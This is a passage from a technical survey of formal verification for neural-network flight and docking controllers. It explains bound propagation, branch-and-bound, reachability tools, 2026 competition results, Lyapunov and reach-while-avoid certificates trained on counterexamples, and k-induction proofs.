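−αe ≤ ReLU(−e) ≤ −0.5e + 0.5

To find an upper bound on e′, the verifier takes the lower line for the first neuron, because its weight is negative, and the upper line for the second:

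e′ ≤ e − 0.5αe + 0.5(−0.5e + 0.5) = (0.75 − 0.5α)e + 0.25

The right side is largest at e = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5α. The lower bound is −(1 − 0.5α). With α = 0, the bounds on the next error are ±1.0, which is tighter than interval arithmetic gives but still doesn't prove the requirement. With α = 1, the bounds are ±0.5, which is the true range.

A slope of 1 isn't the best choice for every neuron, so verifiers tune the slopes by gradient descent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can make a proof fail but can't make the verifier accept a false property.

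In a deeper network, the verifier combines these lines layer by layer. It handles linear steps exactly and bounds each nonlinear step with a line above and a line below. Li and colleagues apply this method to any function they can write as a chain of simple operations. For a Lyapunov condition, the chain includes the controller, the equations of motion and the Lyapunov function. The result is a linear lower bound on the quantity that must stay positive. Minimizing this bound over a box takes little computation, because the verifier only has to set each input to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if it is negative. The bounds are also differentiable, so training can use them to adjust the controller.

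### Splitting what the bounds can't decide

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier uses branch-and-bound, which splits the region into parts and bounds each one separately. It sets aside the parts it has proved, keeps splitting the rest, and stops if it finds a real counterexample.

In the altitude example, a single split at e = 0 gives the exact answer even with a poor choice of slope. For e between 0 and 1, the first neuron is always on and the second is always off. Both are now linear, so the bounds involve no approximation, and the next error lies between 0 and 0.5. In the other half, it lies between −0.5 and 0. Interval arithmetic gains less from the same split because it still treats e and the command as independent, and its range shrinks only to ±1.0. Splitting each side of zero into ten equal parts narrows that range to ±0.55.

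Splitting the input region works well when the network has few inputs, but the number of parts grows quickly as inputs are added. Cutting every input range in half gives 16 parts for a four-dimensional state and 4,096 for a twelve-dimensional one. The alternative is to split on a neuron, with one case where it is on and one where it is off. Only neurons that can be on for some inputs in the region and off for others need to be split.

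But fixing a neuron doesn't automatically tighten the bounds. When the first altitude neuron is on, ReLU(e) = e, and a slope of 0 for the second neuron gives the lower bound e′ ≥ 0.5e. Over the full range of e, this allows values down to −0.5, even though the first neuron is on only if e ≥ 0. The verifier can use that condition by subtracting βe from the bound, where β ≥ 0. For e ≥ 0, the subtraction can't raise the bound, so the bound remains valid. With β = 0.5 it becomes e′ ≥ 0, and 0 is the exact minimum in this case.

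The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN is named after these two kinds of adjustable number. Much of its speed comes from graphics processors, which can bound tens of thousands of parts at once.

### Following the vehicle for many steps

A reachability tool repeats the one-step calculation. It starts with a box of states, bounds the controller's commands over that box, and uses the equations of motion to bound the next states. The result is a new box, which becomes the input to the next step. Any excess in one box carries over into the next, where it can grow. For the altitude controller, the bounds develop like this:

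| Method | After one step | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| True range | ±0.5 | ±0.001 |
| Linear bounds, slope 1 | ±0.5 | ±0.001 |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 | ±1.0 | ±1.0 |
| Interval arithmetic | ±1.5 | ±57.7 |

The controller halves the error at every step, but interval arithmetic can't rule out instability, and linear bounds with slope 0 can't show any decrease in the error.

In two or more dimensions, boxes also fit badly around a set that rotates. Suppose the true set is a square that rotates by 45 degrees per step. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is 1.41 times as wide. At the next step the tool rotates that box and draws a new one around it, so the width grows by the same factor again. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. A box also discards the relationships between variables. If the deputies far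 from the chief are fast and the close ones are slow, a box around all of them includes deputies that are both close and fast, which would break the speed limit.

One remedy is to use more flexible shapes. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses zonotopes, which can have slanted sides, so they can turn with the set. Another remedy is to bound the state at each step directly in terms of the starting state, which preserves the connections between variables and between steps. *Closing the Loop*, published in September 2026, introduces CLIPPER, a tool that computes boxes first and uses this slower method only at the steps where the boxes fail.

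CLIPPER can also split the set in the middle of a flight, whereas most tools split only the starting region. In two tests with 96 parts each, splitting mid-flight made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller but took 15 to 25% more computing time.

### One-step queries in the 2026 competition

Verifiers now handle many one-step control queries well. The 2026 contest compared 13 tools, and five of its benchmarks involve controllers or advisory systems:

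| Benchmark | Subject of the queries | Queries | Tools that solved all |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Rules for turn advisories | 186 | 3 |
| Cersyve | Safety certificates for small control tasks | 12 | 3 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Lyapunov condition for a quadrotor in a vertical plane | 80 | 2 |
| LinearizeNN | Camera-based controller for taxiing aircraft | 60 | 9 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Car controller | 50 | 1 |

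Alpha-beta-CROWN won the contest with full marks on all five. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and solved everything except one of the cruise-control queries. In 2017, the original ACAS Xu checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of about two minutes each.

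The tools differed most clearly on the Lyapunov queries. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 and found counterexamples for the other 12, while no other tool proved any. These proofs apply to a simplified quadrotor because, as Ladner and colleagues explain, a small ReLU network replaces the real equations of motion.

On the 50 cruise-control queries, alpha-beta-CROWN reported 34 proofs, and two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to more than 50, at least one query has both a reported proof and a reported counterexample. The rules allow this when a counterexample breaks the requirement so narrowly that rounding can decide the result.

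The Cersyve and Lyapunov queries matter most for flight control because they concern certificates that cover all future time. The verifier doesn't have to propagate a set of states through time, so its errors can't accumulate. Training becomes harder instead, because it has to produce a certificate that satisfies the condition.

### Multi-step flights in September 2026

The evidence on longer flights is less encouraging. ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison of tools that verify moving systems, and its 2025 edition had 12 tasks with neural controllers. *Closing the Loop* reran all 12 with CLIPPER and five other tools. It replaced continuous motion with fixed time steps, so these are not the official competition results, and a tool's performance may differ between the two settings. Four of the tasks involve flight:

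| Task | State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Horizon | CLIPPER | Other tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude control | 6 | 64, 64, 64 | 30 steps (3 s) | Proof in 3.5 s | Proofs in 2.4 s and 20 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 100, 100, 20 | 20 steps (2 s) | Property false; sets in 14.6 s | One tool computed the sets, in 61.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 64, 64, 64 | 50 steps (5 s) | No result | No result |
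| 2D docking | 4 | 256, 256 | 40 steps (40 s) | No result | No result |

Simulations indicated that four of the 12 tasks' properties were false. CLIPPER proved six of the remaining eight, and CORA, its closest competitor, proved five. CORA was faster on three tasks with vehicles that steer, probably because its zonotopes can turn with the set. For the simulated car, CORA took 13 seconds and CLIPPER took 79.

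The attitude task is to determine whether a rotating rigid body, such as a satellite, avoids a set of unsafe states. In the airplane task, three angles must stay between −1 and 1 radian for two seconds, but they can start as high as 1. A flight that starts with an angle at 1 breaks the requirement as soon as that angle increases.

The quadrotor can start at any altitude between −0.4 and 0.4 and must reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. For a proof, the whole computed range must fit into this band at a single step, so its width has to shrink from 0.8 to at most 0.12. Loose bounds can easily hide such a contraction, as the altitude example shows.

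Verification fails for docking even though it has the fewest state variables of the four and linear equations of motion. The choice of starting states probably contributes. Along each axis, the deputy starts 70 to 106 m from the chief at up to 0.28 m/s. At the nearest corner, 99 m away, it can start at up to 0.396 m/s, which is only 0.007 m/s below the speed limit of 0.403 m/s. Full thrust along one axis for one second changes the velocity by 0.083 m/s, so even a small error in the bounds on the thrust can push the computed set over the limit. The simulations found no violation, so it remains open whether this controller always keeps to the limit.

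### Exact certification with Hyperlyve

Hyperlyve (November 2026) proves stability by training a ReLU network V as a Lyapunov function for an existing controller, then checking V separately on each of its linear pieces. This method doesn't require following the vehicle step by step.

Checking that V is positive is easy on a single piece. A linear function takes its smallest value at a corner, so the program only has to evaluate the corners. The second condition is that V decreases along every trajectory. In continuous time this means

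∇V(s) · ṡ < 0

where ∇V is the gradient of V and ṡ is the rate at which the state changes. On one linear piece ∇V is constant, so the verifier only needs to bound the vehicle's motion. Alpha-beta-CROWN has to bound V and the motion together, which tends to give looser results. Hyperlyve still uses linear bounds and splitting for the motion, and with unlimited time the method is sound and complete apart from numerical limits. Any counterexamples go back into the training of V.

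For an inverted pendulum with a small neural controller, Hyperlyve found and certified a Lyapunov function in 11 seconds, while three earlier methods took between 5 and 12 minutes. A much harder test used a two-jointed robot arm with four state variables and a controller with four hidden layers of 64 neurons each. Hyperlyve took 53 minutes, two of the other methods reached the one-hour limit, and the third stopped with an error. Each method trained its own Lyapunov function, and the networks differed in size, so the times compare complete procedures rather than verifiers alone. None of the stability tests involved a flight vehicle.

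Because V can't decrease at the target, Hyperlyve leaves out all states within 0.000001 of it in every coordinate. Yarbrough and colleagues put the corresponding distance at about 0.0001 for one competing tool and 0.01 for another.

They also call the whole box of states certified, and count this as an advantage over methods that certify only a region of attraction inside it. But the two conditions alone don't keep a vehicle inside the box. Unless something else does, the guarantee covers only starting states in a level set of V that fits inside the box.

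## Training on counterexamples together with a safety certificate

Hyperlyve trains a Lyapunov function for a controller that it leaves unchanged. If the controller doesn't make the vehicle settle, no valid Lyapunov function exists and the training can't succeed. Training the controller and the certificate together avoids this problem, because the training can then change either one when a proof fails.

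### Neural Lyapunov Control

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) divides the work between a learner and a falsifier. The learner adjusts the controller and the Lyapunov function V by gradient descent. The falsifier searches for states where V breaks a Lyapunov condition and adds them to the learner's training data. The loop ends when the falsifier shows that no such states remain.

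The learner minimises a quantity called the Lyapunov risk. With the target at the origin, it is

V(0)² + average over the sampled states of [max(0, −V(s)) + max(0, ∇V(s) · ṡ)]

The first max is positive where V is negative, and the second is positive where V increases along the vehicle's path. A risk of zero is weak evidence, partly because the risk is computed only at the samples. A function that is zero everywhere also has zero risk but proves nothing. The falsifier searches everywhere outside a tiny ball around the target for states where V(s) ≤ 0 or ∇V(s) · ṡ ≥ 0, so it rejects this function.

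Chang and colleagues ran this search with dReal, a solver for nonlinear constraints that tolerates a small numerical error. Because of this tolerance, a violation that dReal reports may be only a near miss, but dReal never overlooks a real violation. Any near miss it reports is used as another training state.

The controller starts from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical linear controller for small deviations from the target, because gradient descent rarely finds a good controller from random weights. The trained controller was almost always linear too, so the neural network in these experiments was mainly the certificate.

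One of the four test problems was a ducted-fan aircraft in hover, with six state variables. Learning took 24 minutes and falsification 51 seconds. Across the experiments, the certified regions of attraction were 300% to 600% larger than those of LQR. For the aircraft, though, the team relaxed the conditions slightly after learning had converged to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so the conditions dReal confirmed are a little weaker than those the theory requires.

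Later work often replaces the solver with a faster search, such as *projected gradient descent*, which starts from a state and repeatedly moves it in the direction that makes the violation worse, without leaving the region of interest. *PolarNet* (2026) describes this method as a way to make training more efficient. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) uses it to collect counterexamples, then refines the region of attraction in a second stage. The search is good at finding violations, but it can miss some, so a sound verifier still has to make the final check.

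Stability alone isn't enough for the docking task, so the certificate must also account for unsafe states. As Chang and colleagues point out, a stable vehicle may stray arbitrarily far before it returns, and it could break any speed limit on the way.

### The reach-while-avoid certificate

Mandal and colleagues use a single function V for both halves of the docking requirement. It comes with three numbers, α, β and ε, where α > β and ε > 0. As before, g(s) is the state that follows s in the closed loop. V is a reach-while-avoid certificate if it meets these conditions:

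- Start: V(s) ≤ β for every starting state s.
- Decrease: if s is not a goal state and V(s) ≤ β, then V(s) − V(g(s)) ≥ ε.
- Unsafe: V(s) ≥ α for every unsafe state s.

V must also have a lower bound, which I'll write as ψ here.

The proof is short. A deputy that starts outside the goal has V ≤ β. Until it reaches the goal, every step lowers V by at least ε, so V stays at or below β. The deputy therefore can't be in an unsafe state, where V would be at least α. After t steps outside the goal, V is at most β − tε. But V can't fall below ψ, so the deputy can't stay outside the goal for more than (β − ψ)/ε steps.

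The altitude controller from the previous section, which halves the error e at every step, is a simple example. Let the starting states have |e| ≤ 1, the goal |e| ≤ 0.1 and the unsafe region |e| ≥ 1.5. Then V(e) = |e| is a certificate with β = 1 and α = 1.5. Outside the goal, each step lowers V by |e|/2, which is more than 0.05, so ε = 0.05 works. V is never negative, so the time limit is (1 − 0)/0.05 = 20 steps, although the controller actually needs at most four.

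The guarantee holds only until the deputy reaches the goal, because the decrease condition exempts goal states. On the next step, the deputy could drift out again or even speed up. That is acceptable if docking ends the flight, but a drone that has to hover at its goal would need a stronger certificate.

### Turning the conditions into a loss

Each condition becomes a term that is zero when the training states satisfy it with a little to spare:

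- Start term: the average of max(0, V(s) − β + δ₁) over the starting states.
- Decrease term: 10 times the average of max(0, V(g(s)) − V(s) + ε + δ₂) over states with V(s) ≤ β that are neither goal nor unsafe.
- Unsafe term: a weight times the average of max(0, α − V(s) + δ₃) over the unsafe states.

The decrease term has a weight of 10 because the decrease condition is harder to satisfy than the start condition. The δs are small positive margins. They rule out the flat function that had zero risk in the 2019 version, because the decrease term equals 10(ε + δ₂) if V never changes.

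Suppose V rises by 0.02 on the step from s to g(s). Gradient descent can correct this by lowering V at g(s), raising V at s, or changing the controller's command so that the deputy reaches a different state. The gradient reaches the controller through the equations of motion, without a reward function.

Raising V at s can push V(s) above β, where the decrease condition no longer applies. The loss can then shrink simply because the certificate covers fewer states. The start term counteracts this by keeping V low at the starting states. Mandal and colleagues sampled more starting states because, with too few in the data, V could settle above β wherever possible.

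The loss contains nothing about fuel or flight time. Those enter only through the initial controller, which comes from ordinary reinforcement learning.

### The loop with Marabou

The full procedure, with some details from the companion paper by Mandal and colleagues, is:

1. Train an initial controller with PPO. Then train the certificate alone for a few iterations, so that its random weights don't throw the controller off.
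2. Train both networks together until the loss on the training states is exactly zero.
3. Use Marabou to search for any state that breaks a condition. To keep the queries short, split the state space into equal parts and check each separately.
4. If Marabou finds a counterexample, sample more states near it, add them to the data with extra weight, and return to step 2 at a fiftieth of the original learning rate.
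5. If Marabou proves that there are no counterexamples, stop.

The controller has two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and the certificate has two of 30. Mandal and colleagues looked for the smallest networks with which the loop would finish in reasonable time. A query about the decrease condition contains the controller once and the certificate twice, once for s and once for g(s), for a total of 160 ReLU neurons. The equations of motion add no cases because the next state is a linear function of the current state and the thrust, but limiting the thrust to 1 newton and approximating the speed limit add a few.

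Checking an entire flight directly would take at least 50 copies of the controller, one for each step, and these already contain 2,000 neurons.

### Filtering

In the plain version of the method, the certificate network has to learn high values for unsafe states and low values near the goal. Because a simple formula already describes both sets, Mandal and colleagues put a filter in front of the network that returns −10 for every goal state and 1.2 for every unsafe state. The network computes V only for the remaining states. With β = 1 and α = 1.00001, the unsafe condition holds automatically and needs neither a loss term nor a verifier query.

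The filter also helps with the decrease condition. Without it, a randomly initialised network might give some goal states a value above β, so that V would rise when a deputy arrived there. Training would have to correct this before docking counted as a decrease. With −10 hard-coded, a step into the goal from a nearby state with an ordinary value counts as a large drop from the start of training. The verifier goes further and accepts any step into the goal, whatever V was before.

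Hard-coding V for unsafe states doesn't assume that the deputy is safe, because the verifier still has to show that no state with V(s) ≤ β outside the goal and unsafe sets leads to an unsafe state in one step. If the controller can break the speed limit from such a state, V jumps to 1.2 and the proof fails. The difficulty now lies in the controller's behaviour near the boundary rather than in the shape of V there.

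Mandal and colleagues compared the two versions on squares of starting positions around the chief. In each task, the deputy also had to stay within a square extending 1 m further on every side. Each task had five independent trials with a limit of 12 hours:

| Starting x and y | Plain certificates proved | Filtered certificates proved |
|---|---|---|
| Within ±1 m | 1 of 5, in 3.0 hours | 5 of 5, in 1.4 hours on average |
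| Within ±2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, in 1.9 hours |
| Within ±3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5, in 1.8 hours |
| Within ±4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Within ±5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The plain version was their own implementation of earlier work, so both methods used the same verifier, but it may understate the older method's performance. The gap between the two methods is still large. At ±3 m, the two successful trials finished within 2.7 hours, after two or three rounds of counterexamples, while the other three were still failing after 12 hours. Restarting with a new random seed may therefore be a better use of time at ±3 m than waiting for a slow trial to finish.

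### Composing certificates

Mandal and colleagues extend the proof beyond 3 m in stages, working outwards from the chief. Suppose a first controller π₀ and certificate V₀ cover starts within ±3 m. The second stage covers starts within ±5 m, and its controller π₁ only has to bring the deputy to the original docking region or to a state that is safe for the first stage and has V₀(s) ≤ β, because π₀ can finish from there. The third stage then aims for the states where V₁(s) ≤ β, and so on.

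In flight, a switching program picks the innermost stage whose starting region contains the deputy. It runs that stage's controller until the deputy reaches the stage's goal, then switches to the next stage inward. Each stage takes finitely many steps and there are finitely many stages, so the deputy eventually docks. The program needs the certificates as well as the controllers because it evaluates V to determine when to switch. Five stages require five controllers and four certificates, with only 440 neurons in total.

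The longest chain reached ±11 m:

| Stage | Starting x and y | Trials that succeeded | Average rounds | Fastest trial | Average successful trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within ±3 m | 2 of 5 | 2.5 | 61 min | 111 min |
| 2 | Within ±5 m | 5 of 5 | 4.4 | 48 min | 118 min |
| 3 | Within ±7 m | 5 of 5 | 2.8 | 44 min | 61 min |
| 4 | Within ±9 m | 5 of 5 | 3.4 | 63 min | 114 min |
| 5 | Within ±11 m | 5 of 5 | 2.6 | 129 min | 249 min |

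Mandal and colleagues give the total as a little over 5.7 hours. This sums the fastest of the five trials at each stage, so it assumes that all five run in parallel and only the fastest is kept. Averaging the successful trials at each stage instead gives a total of 10.9 hours. Both totals are shorter than the single 12-hour run without intervention, which failed to produce a proof even at ±4 m. But the proof extends only to ±11 m, far short of the original benchmark, where the deputy starts 150 m out.

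### Which starting speeds the proof covers

All the starting states are at rest, as in the simulated flights, so the main result applies to a deputy that is stationary relative to the chief when the controller takes over.

The proof covers some moving states. It holds from any state with V(s) ≤ β that isn't unsafe, even one outside the starting set. Composition depends on this, because a deputy is normally moving when one stage ends and the next begins. Before engaging the controller, an operator could also measure the state and evaluate the certificate once to check that the value is at most β. If the value is higher, the deputy may well dock safely, but this isn't proven. The number of moving states that pass this test is unreported, and it would matter for a spacecraft that arrives under another controller.

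### A deadline of several years

The certificate also limits how long docking can take, and the limit is extremely loose. Mandal and colleagues used β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷. If V never goes below −10, the limit for one stage is

(β − ψ)/ε = (1 + 10)/10⁻⁷ = 1.1 × 10⁸ steps

The papers give the length of a step only as a symbol, but one second is consistent with simulated flights of about 50 steps at speeds near 0.2 m/s. If each step is one second, the deputy is guaranteed to dock within about 3.5 years. Five stages, each with the same limit, would allow more than 17 years in total.

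Even this assumes that −10 is the lowest value the network gives to any state outside the goal, but −10 is only the value that the filter assigns to goal states. The true minimum could be higher or lower, and each unit of difference changes the deadline by 10 million steps, or 116 days. The companion paper makes the lower bound an explicit condition, V(s) ≥ γ, and finds γ by starting from a guess and using Marabou to search for a state with a lower value. If there is one, its value becomes the new guess, and the search repeats until no state has a lower value. Mandal and colleagues don't report the γ this produces, so the certified deadline is unknown.

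The limit of years for the deputy is a worst case, because it assumes that V falls by only the minimum amount at every step. The networks were trained for a much larger decrease. The margin δ₂ was 10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁷, so zero loss means that V falls by at least 10⁻⁴ at every training state to which the decrease term applies. If that held everywhere, the limit for one stage would shrink to 110,000 steps, or about 31 hours. Marabou could test larger values of ε on the finished networks without retraining. An ε of 10⁻⁷ is also uncomfortably close to rounding error, because neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart in 32-bit arithmetic.

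A different certificate can tighten the deadline for the same controller. In the altitude example, V(e) = |e| gave a deadline of 20 steps. With V(e) = log₂|e| outside the goal, each halving of the error lowers V by exactly 1. V starts at 0 or below and stays above −3.33 until the error is within the goal, which gives an exact deadline of four steps. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) lets the certificate depend on time, so the claim can include a fixed deadline. For systems with random disturbances, it proves a lower bound on the probability of success. It uses polynomial certificates, partly because learned ones remain difficult to verify against hard constraints.

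### When the loop doesn't finish

The loop may never end, because retraining can create counterexamples as fast as it removes them. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes the same situation for probabilistic certificates, where the procedure alternates between learning and verification until it finds a certificate or runs out of time. Running out of time is inconclusive. It can happen even when the controller is safe, if the certificate network is too small to represent a valid V or if training never finds one.

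The training also depends on the initial controller. Chang and colleagues needed to start from an LQR controller, and the docking work started from a PPO controller that could already dock. Li and colleagues list this need for specially designed initialisation as a general drawback of training on counterexamples, and add that the final models can be slow to verify.

Composition requires the starting regions to grow or the unsafe regions to shrink from stage to stage, but an engineer has to choose by how much. For starts within ±6 m, training with intermediate stages of ±3, ±4 and ±5 m took 2.7 hours with the fastest trials. Using ±2 and ±4 m took 3.7 hours, and using ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±5 m took 5.2 hours. More stages didn't reliably help, and Mandal and colleagues leave good rules for choosing them to future work. In a task with more dimensions, it might not be obvious which way to grow the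 region.

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, observe that existing loops mostly handle single vehicles with few state variables, and extend the method to teams of robots and platoons of road vehicles. Each vehicle gets its own certificates, which depend only on its state and those of nearby vehicles. Networks proved for a small group can carry over to a larger one with the same structure. The task is also stricter, because each vehicle must stay in its goal region after reaching it. The method scales by repeating the same structure across vehicles, so it offers less to a single spacecraft whose state has many dimensions.

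### Neural reach-avoid tubes

Realistic docking is that kind of problem, with 13 state variables, because the spacecraft moves in three dimensions and has to turn to line up with the port. In *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems*, Thorup, Castelletto and colleagues (2026) trained a network for this version. A backward reach-avoid tube is the set of all states from which some sequence of commands leads to the goal within a given time without a collision.

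To compute it, they score each possible flight. Let p(s) be zero or negative exactly when s is in the goal, and q(s) zero or negative exactly when the spacecraft is in the forbidden region around the target. The score is

min over arrival times τ of max{ p(s(τ)), max over all times up to τ of −q(s) }

A score of zero or less means the flight reached the goal without crossing the edge of the forbidden region. The value function gives the best score achievable from each state, and the tube consists of the states where that score is at most zero. Near the tube's edge, the thrusters to fire are those that lower the value function fastest.

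The exact value function satisfies a known differential equation, but solving it on a grid with 51 points per dimension would take about 10²² points. Thorup and colleagues instead train a network to approximate the value function. The loss penalises violations of the equation, and a planner that simulates many possible flights supplies target values for sampled states. Training starts with very short flights and works up to 10 seconds. At each checkpoint, it moves to longer flights only if the network's values agree well enough with the planner's on states held back from training.

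The paper calls this a "train-verify-refine" cycle, but the verification is a test on samples, so the guarantee is different in kind from that of the docking certificates. A reach-while-avoid certificate doesn't have to approximate anything accurately, because any V that satisfies the inequalities everywhere is a proof. An approximate value function can be wrong in either direction, so a state just outside the true tube may appear to be inside it.

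For a simpler docking task with six state variables, the network could be compared with a grid solution. It correctly classified 81% of the states in the grid's tube as inside. It also classified 0.15% of the states outside the grid's tube as inside, although some of these may be errors in the grid. For the 13-variable task, the only evidence is simulation. From 10,000 random starts, 98.88% of flights docked, 0.58% collided and the rest ran out of time. If each start is an independent draw, the 95% confidence interval for the collision rate from such starts is about 0.44% to 0.75%. Some of the 58 collisions may have been unavoidable, since the sampling excluded only starts that were already inside the obstacle or at the goal. Many starts also lay outside the learned tube, where a separate safety filter took over whenever the vehicle came too close to a collision.

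The task is much closer to a real docking. The spacecraft has to arrive within 10 cm of the port's axis, with less than 0.02 m/s of sideways motion and the right orientation, whereas the proved controllers only have to enter a 0.7 m square at an allowed speed. Thorup and colleagues tried several alternatives from the same 500 starting points. The best of these docked in 83% of flights and needed over 12 seconds of computation per command, while the new controller docked in 99.2% and needed 16 milliseconds per command on a workstation.

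Both lines of work leave out disturbances, and the 2026 simulations also assume a target that doesn't tumble. Thorup and colleagues plan to look into neural network verification next. Their network will be harder to verify than the docking certificates because it takes 13 state variables and time as inputs and has three hidden layers of 512 neurons with sine activations.

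## Choosing the network, reward and task so that a proof is possible

Training on counterexamples changes a network's weights but not its size, its inputs or the task. An engineer can change those too to make verification easier, which researchers call design for verification. Mandal and colleagues tried this on the docking task in 2024, alongside their work on certificates.

### Redesigning the docking controller

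The team started with the benchmark's original network, which has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Verification was slow, and in many regions the verifier found counterexamples no matter how many steps ahead it checked. In one counterexample, the deputy starts almost at rest 0.74 m from the chief, just outside the docking region, then moves steadily away and turns back only after many steps. Such a flight may still end in docking, but progress is hard to prove when the deputy moves away for so long.

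In counterexample-guided training, this state would have joined the training data. Here the engineers used it as a reason to redesign the controller and train it again:

| Design choice | Original | Redesign | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per hidden layer | 256, 256 | 20, 20 | Faster verification, with enough capacity left to learn the task |
| Activation function | tanh | ReLU | Most verifiers support it |
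| Training starts | Up to 150 m away | Up to 5 m away | Simpler task |
| Docking radius in training | 0.5 m | 0.25 m | Better flying close to the chief |
| Network inputs | Position, velocity, speed, speed limit | Position, velocity | Fewer irregular flights |
| Distance in the reward | Straight-line | Manhattan | Same measure as in the proof |

Network size matters so much because a query about k steps contains k copies of the network. A 12-step query includes 480 neurons with the small network and would include 6,144 with the original.

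Mandal and colleagues removed the speed inputs, even though the task has a speed limit, because they thought a network given the limit as an input was more likely to learn irregular flights in response to it. The reward still penalises speeding, so the network has to learn the limit from position and velocity alone.

The Manhattan distance, d = |x| + |y|, is the sum of the distances along the two axes. It suits a verifier because it is piecewise linear, but it can increase while the straight-line distance decreases. For example, a deputy that moves from (4, 0) to (3.5, 1.5) reduces its straight-line distance from 4 m to 3.8 m but increases its Manhattan distance from 4 m to 5 m. A network trained on the straight-line distance would therefore earn a reward for a move that counts as moving away in the proof.

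The new reward for each step is the increase in

Φ(d) = 2 · 2^(−d/5) + 2 · 2^(−d/0.5)

The first term doubles with every 5 m of progress and the second with every 0.5 m. The reward is about 0.03 for moving from 5 m to 4.8 m and about 0.37 for moving from 0.5 m to 0.3 m, roughly 13 times as much for the same progress. Over a whole flight, the increases add up to the final Φ minus the initial Φ, so backing off and approaching again adds no reward.

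The redesigned controller flies almost straight to the chief from the state where the original wandered off. Since the team made all the changes together, it's hard to tell which mattered most.

### Induction over several steps

An invariant set proves safety from a single step, but some true properties don't follow from a single step. k-induction uses several. The verifier checks that the first k states of every flight are safe, and that any k safe states in a row lead to another safe state. Together, these checks prove that every state is safe, however long the flight lasts. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) applied k-induction to learned controllers for communication networks and proved liveness properties as well as safety.

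A liveness proof usually needs a ranking function, a quantity that keeps falling and can't fall forever. Distance to the chief is the obvious candidate, but it doesn't always fall. A deputy drifting outward at 0.2 m/s needs 2.4 seconds of full thrust to stop, and until then it gets further away whatever the network does. Its speed does fall during that time. Mandal and colleagues therefore combined the two. Let w = |ẋ| + |ẏ| be the Manhattan version of speed. For every state s₀ there must be some k such that the state sₖ, k steps later, satisfies

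d(sₖ) < d(s₀) − ε or w(sₖ) < w(s₀) − ε

where ε is a small positive number. The docking region itself has to be exempt, because a deputy at rest on top of the chief has no distance or speed left to lose.

Now suppose the distance never fell from one step to the next. Then the speed would have to fall by more than ε within some number of steps, then by more than ε again from the state reached, and so on. If w starts at 0.4 m/s, this can happen fewer than 0.4/ε times before the speed would have to be negative. So the distance must fall at some step, which means the deputy eventually moves towards the chief.

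The team used Marabou to check this for positions within ±25 m and velocities within ±0.2 m/s on each axis. They divided the positions into 25 squares and tried each k from 1 to 20 in order. A counterexample for one k did not mean the check had failed, because a larger k might still work. If the verifier timed out, they split the square further.

The final division had 71 subregions, each with a proof. The required k ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. Solve times ranged from 0.02 to 4,296 seconds. Half of the subregions took less than two seconds, and all 71 together took about 3.8 hours, not counting attempts that timed out. The subregions near the chief were the hardest. The deputy has to brake and change direction there, which probably makes the network's behaviour more varied.

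The checked region extends five times as far as the starting positions used in training. The proof covers every state in that region, whereas a simulation at 25 m would have tested only a few flights outside the training range. The proof doesn't cover the speed limit, which the team didn't try to verify with this method.

### Moving closer without arriving

The property doesn't imply docking, because a deputy can satisfy it and still lose any progress it has made. For example, a deputy could use its thrusters to circle the chief every 48 seconds on an ellipse 3 m long and 1.5 m wide. At either end of the long axis it is 1.5 m from the chief, and 12 seconds later it is 0.75 m away. At either end of the short axis it flies at 0.196 m/s, and 12 seconds later at half that speed. From every point in between, either d or w is also lower at some moment in the next 12 seconds. The deputy obeys the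 speed limit and uses less than a third of the available thrust, but it never docks.

Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that a second property is missing, and leave its proof to future work. Once the deputy takes a step towards the chief, it must at some later step be at least ε closer than when it started. This property, as they state it, still wouldn't be enough. The circling deputy satisfies it if ε is small enough, because it gets closer on each approach before moving away again. The property would also have to require that the deputy is still approaching at that later step, so that the argument can be repeated from there.

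The other weak point is that Marabou checked the property only inside the box. The argument applies the property repeatedly along the flight, so it has to hold wherever the deputy goes. A deputy at 25 m and moving outward at 0.2 m/s is outside the box on the next step. That may be harmless, since it needs only 0.24 m to stop.

The velocity bounds worry me more than the position bounds would suggest at first sight.

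A deputy 25 m out is allowed to fly at up to 0.251 m/s, and from rest it can pass 0.2 m/s along one axis in less than three seconds of full thrust. That puts it outside the box, where the proof no longer applies. To fix this, the verifier would have to show that the deputy is back inside the box at the end of each stretch of k steps, or find a smaller region that it never leaves. A reach-while-avoid certificate provides such a region, because V never rises above β on the way to the goal.

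### Polar coordinates, tubes and grids

Before settling on the Manhattan distance, the team tried polar coordinates, which describe the deputy's position by its straight-line distance r and an angle. The property then needs no approximation, because it only requires that either r or its rate of change ṙ fall by more than ε after k steps. The team successfully trained a network with polar inputs after some adjustments to the learning rate and scaling.

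The team found no ready-made polar solution of the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations of motion, so they converted the ordinary solution, which introduced square roots, sines and arctangents. They tried to replace these functions with piecewise linear bounds using a tool called OVERT, but the result was too complex to verify. The change to polar coordinates had moved the nonlinearity from the property to the equations of motion, which the verifier has to handle at every step.

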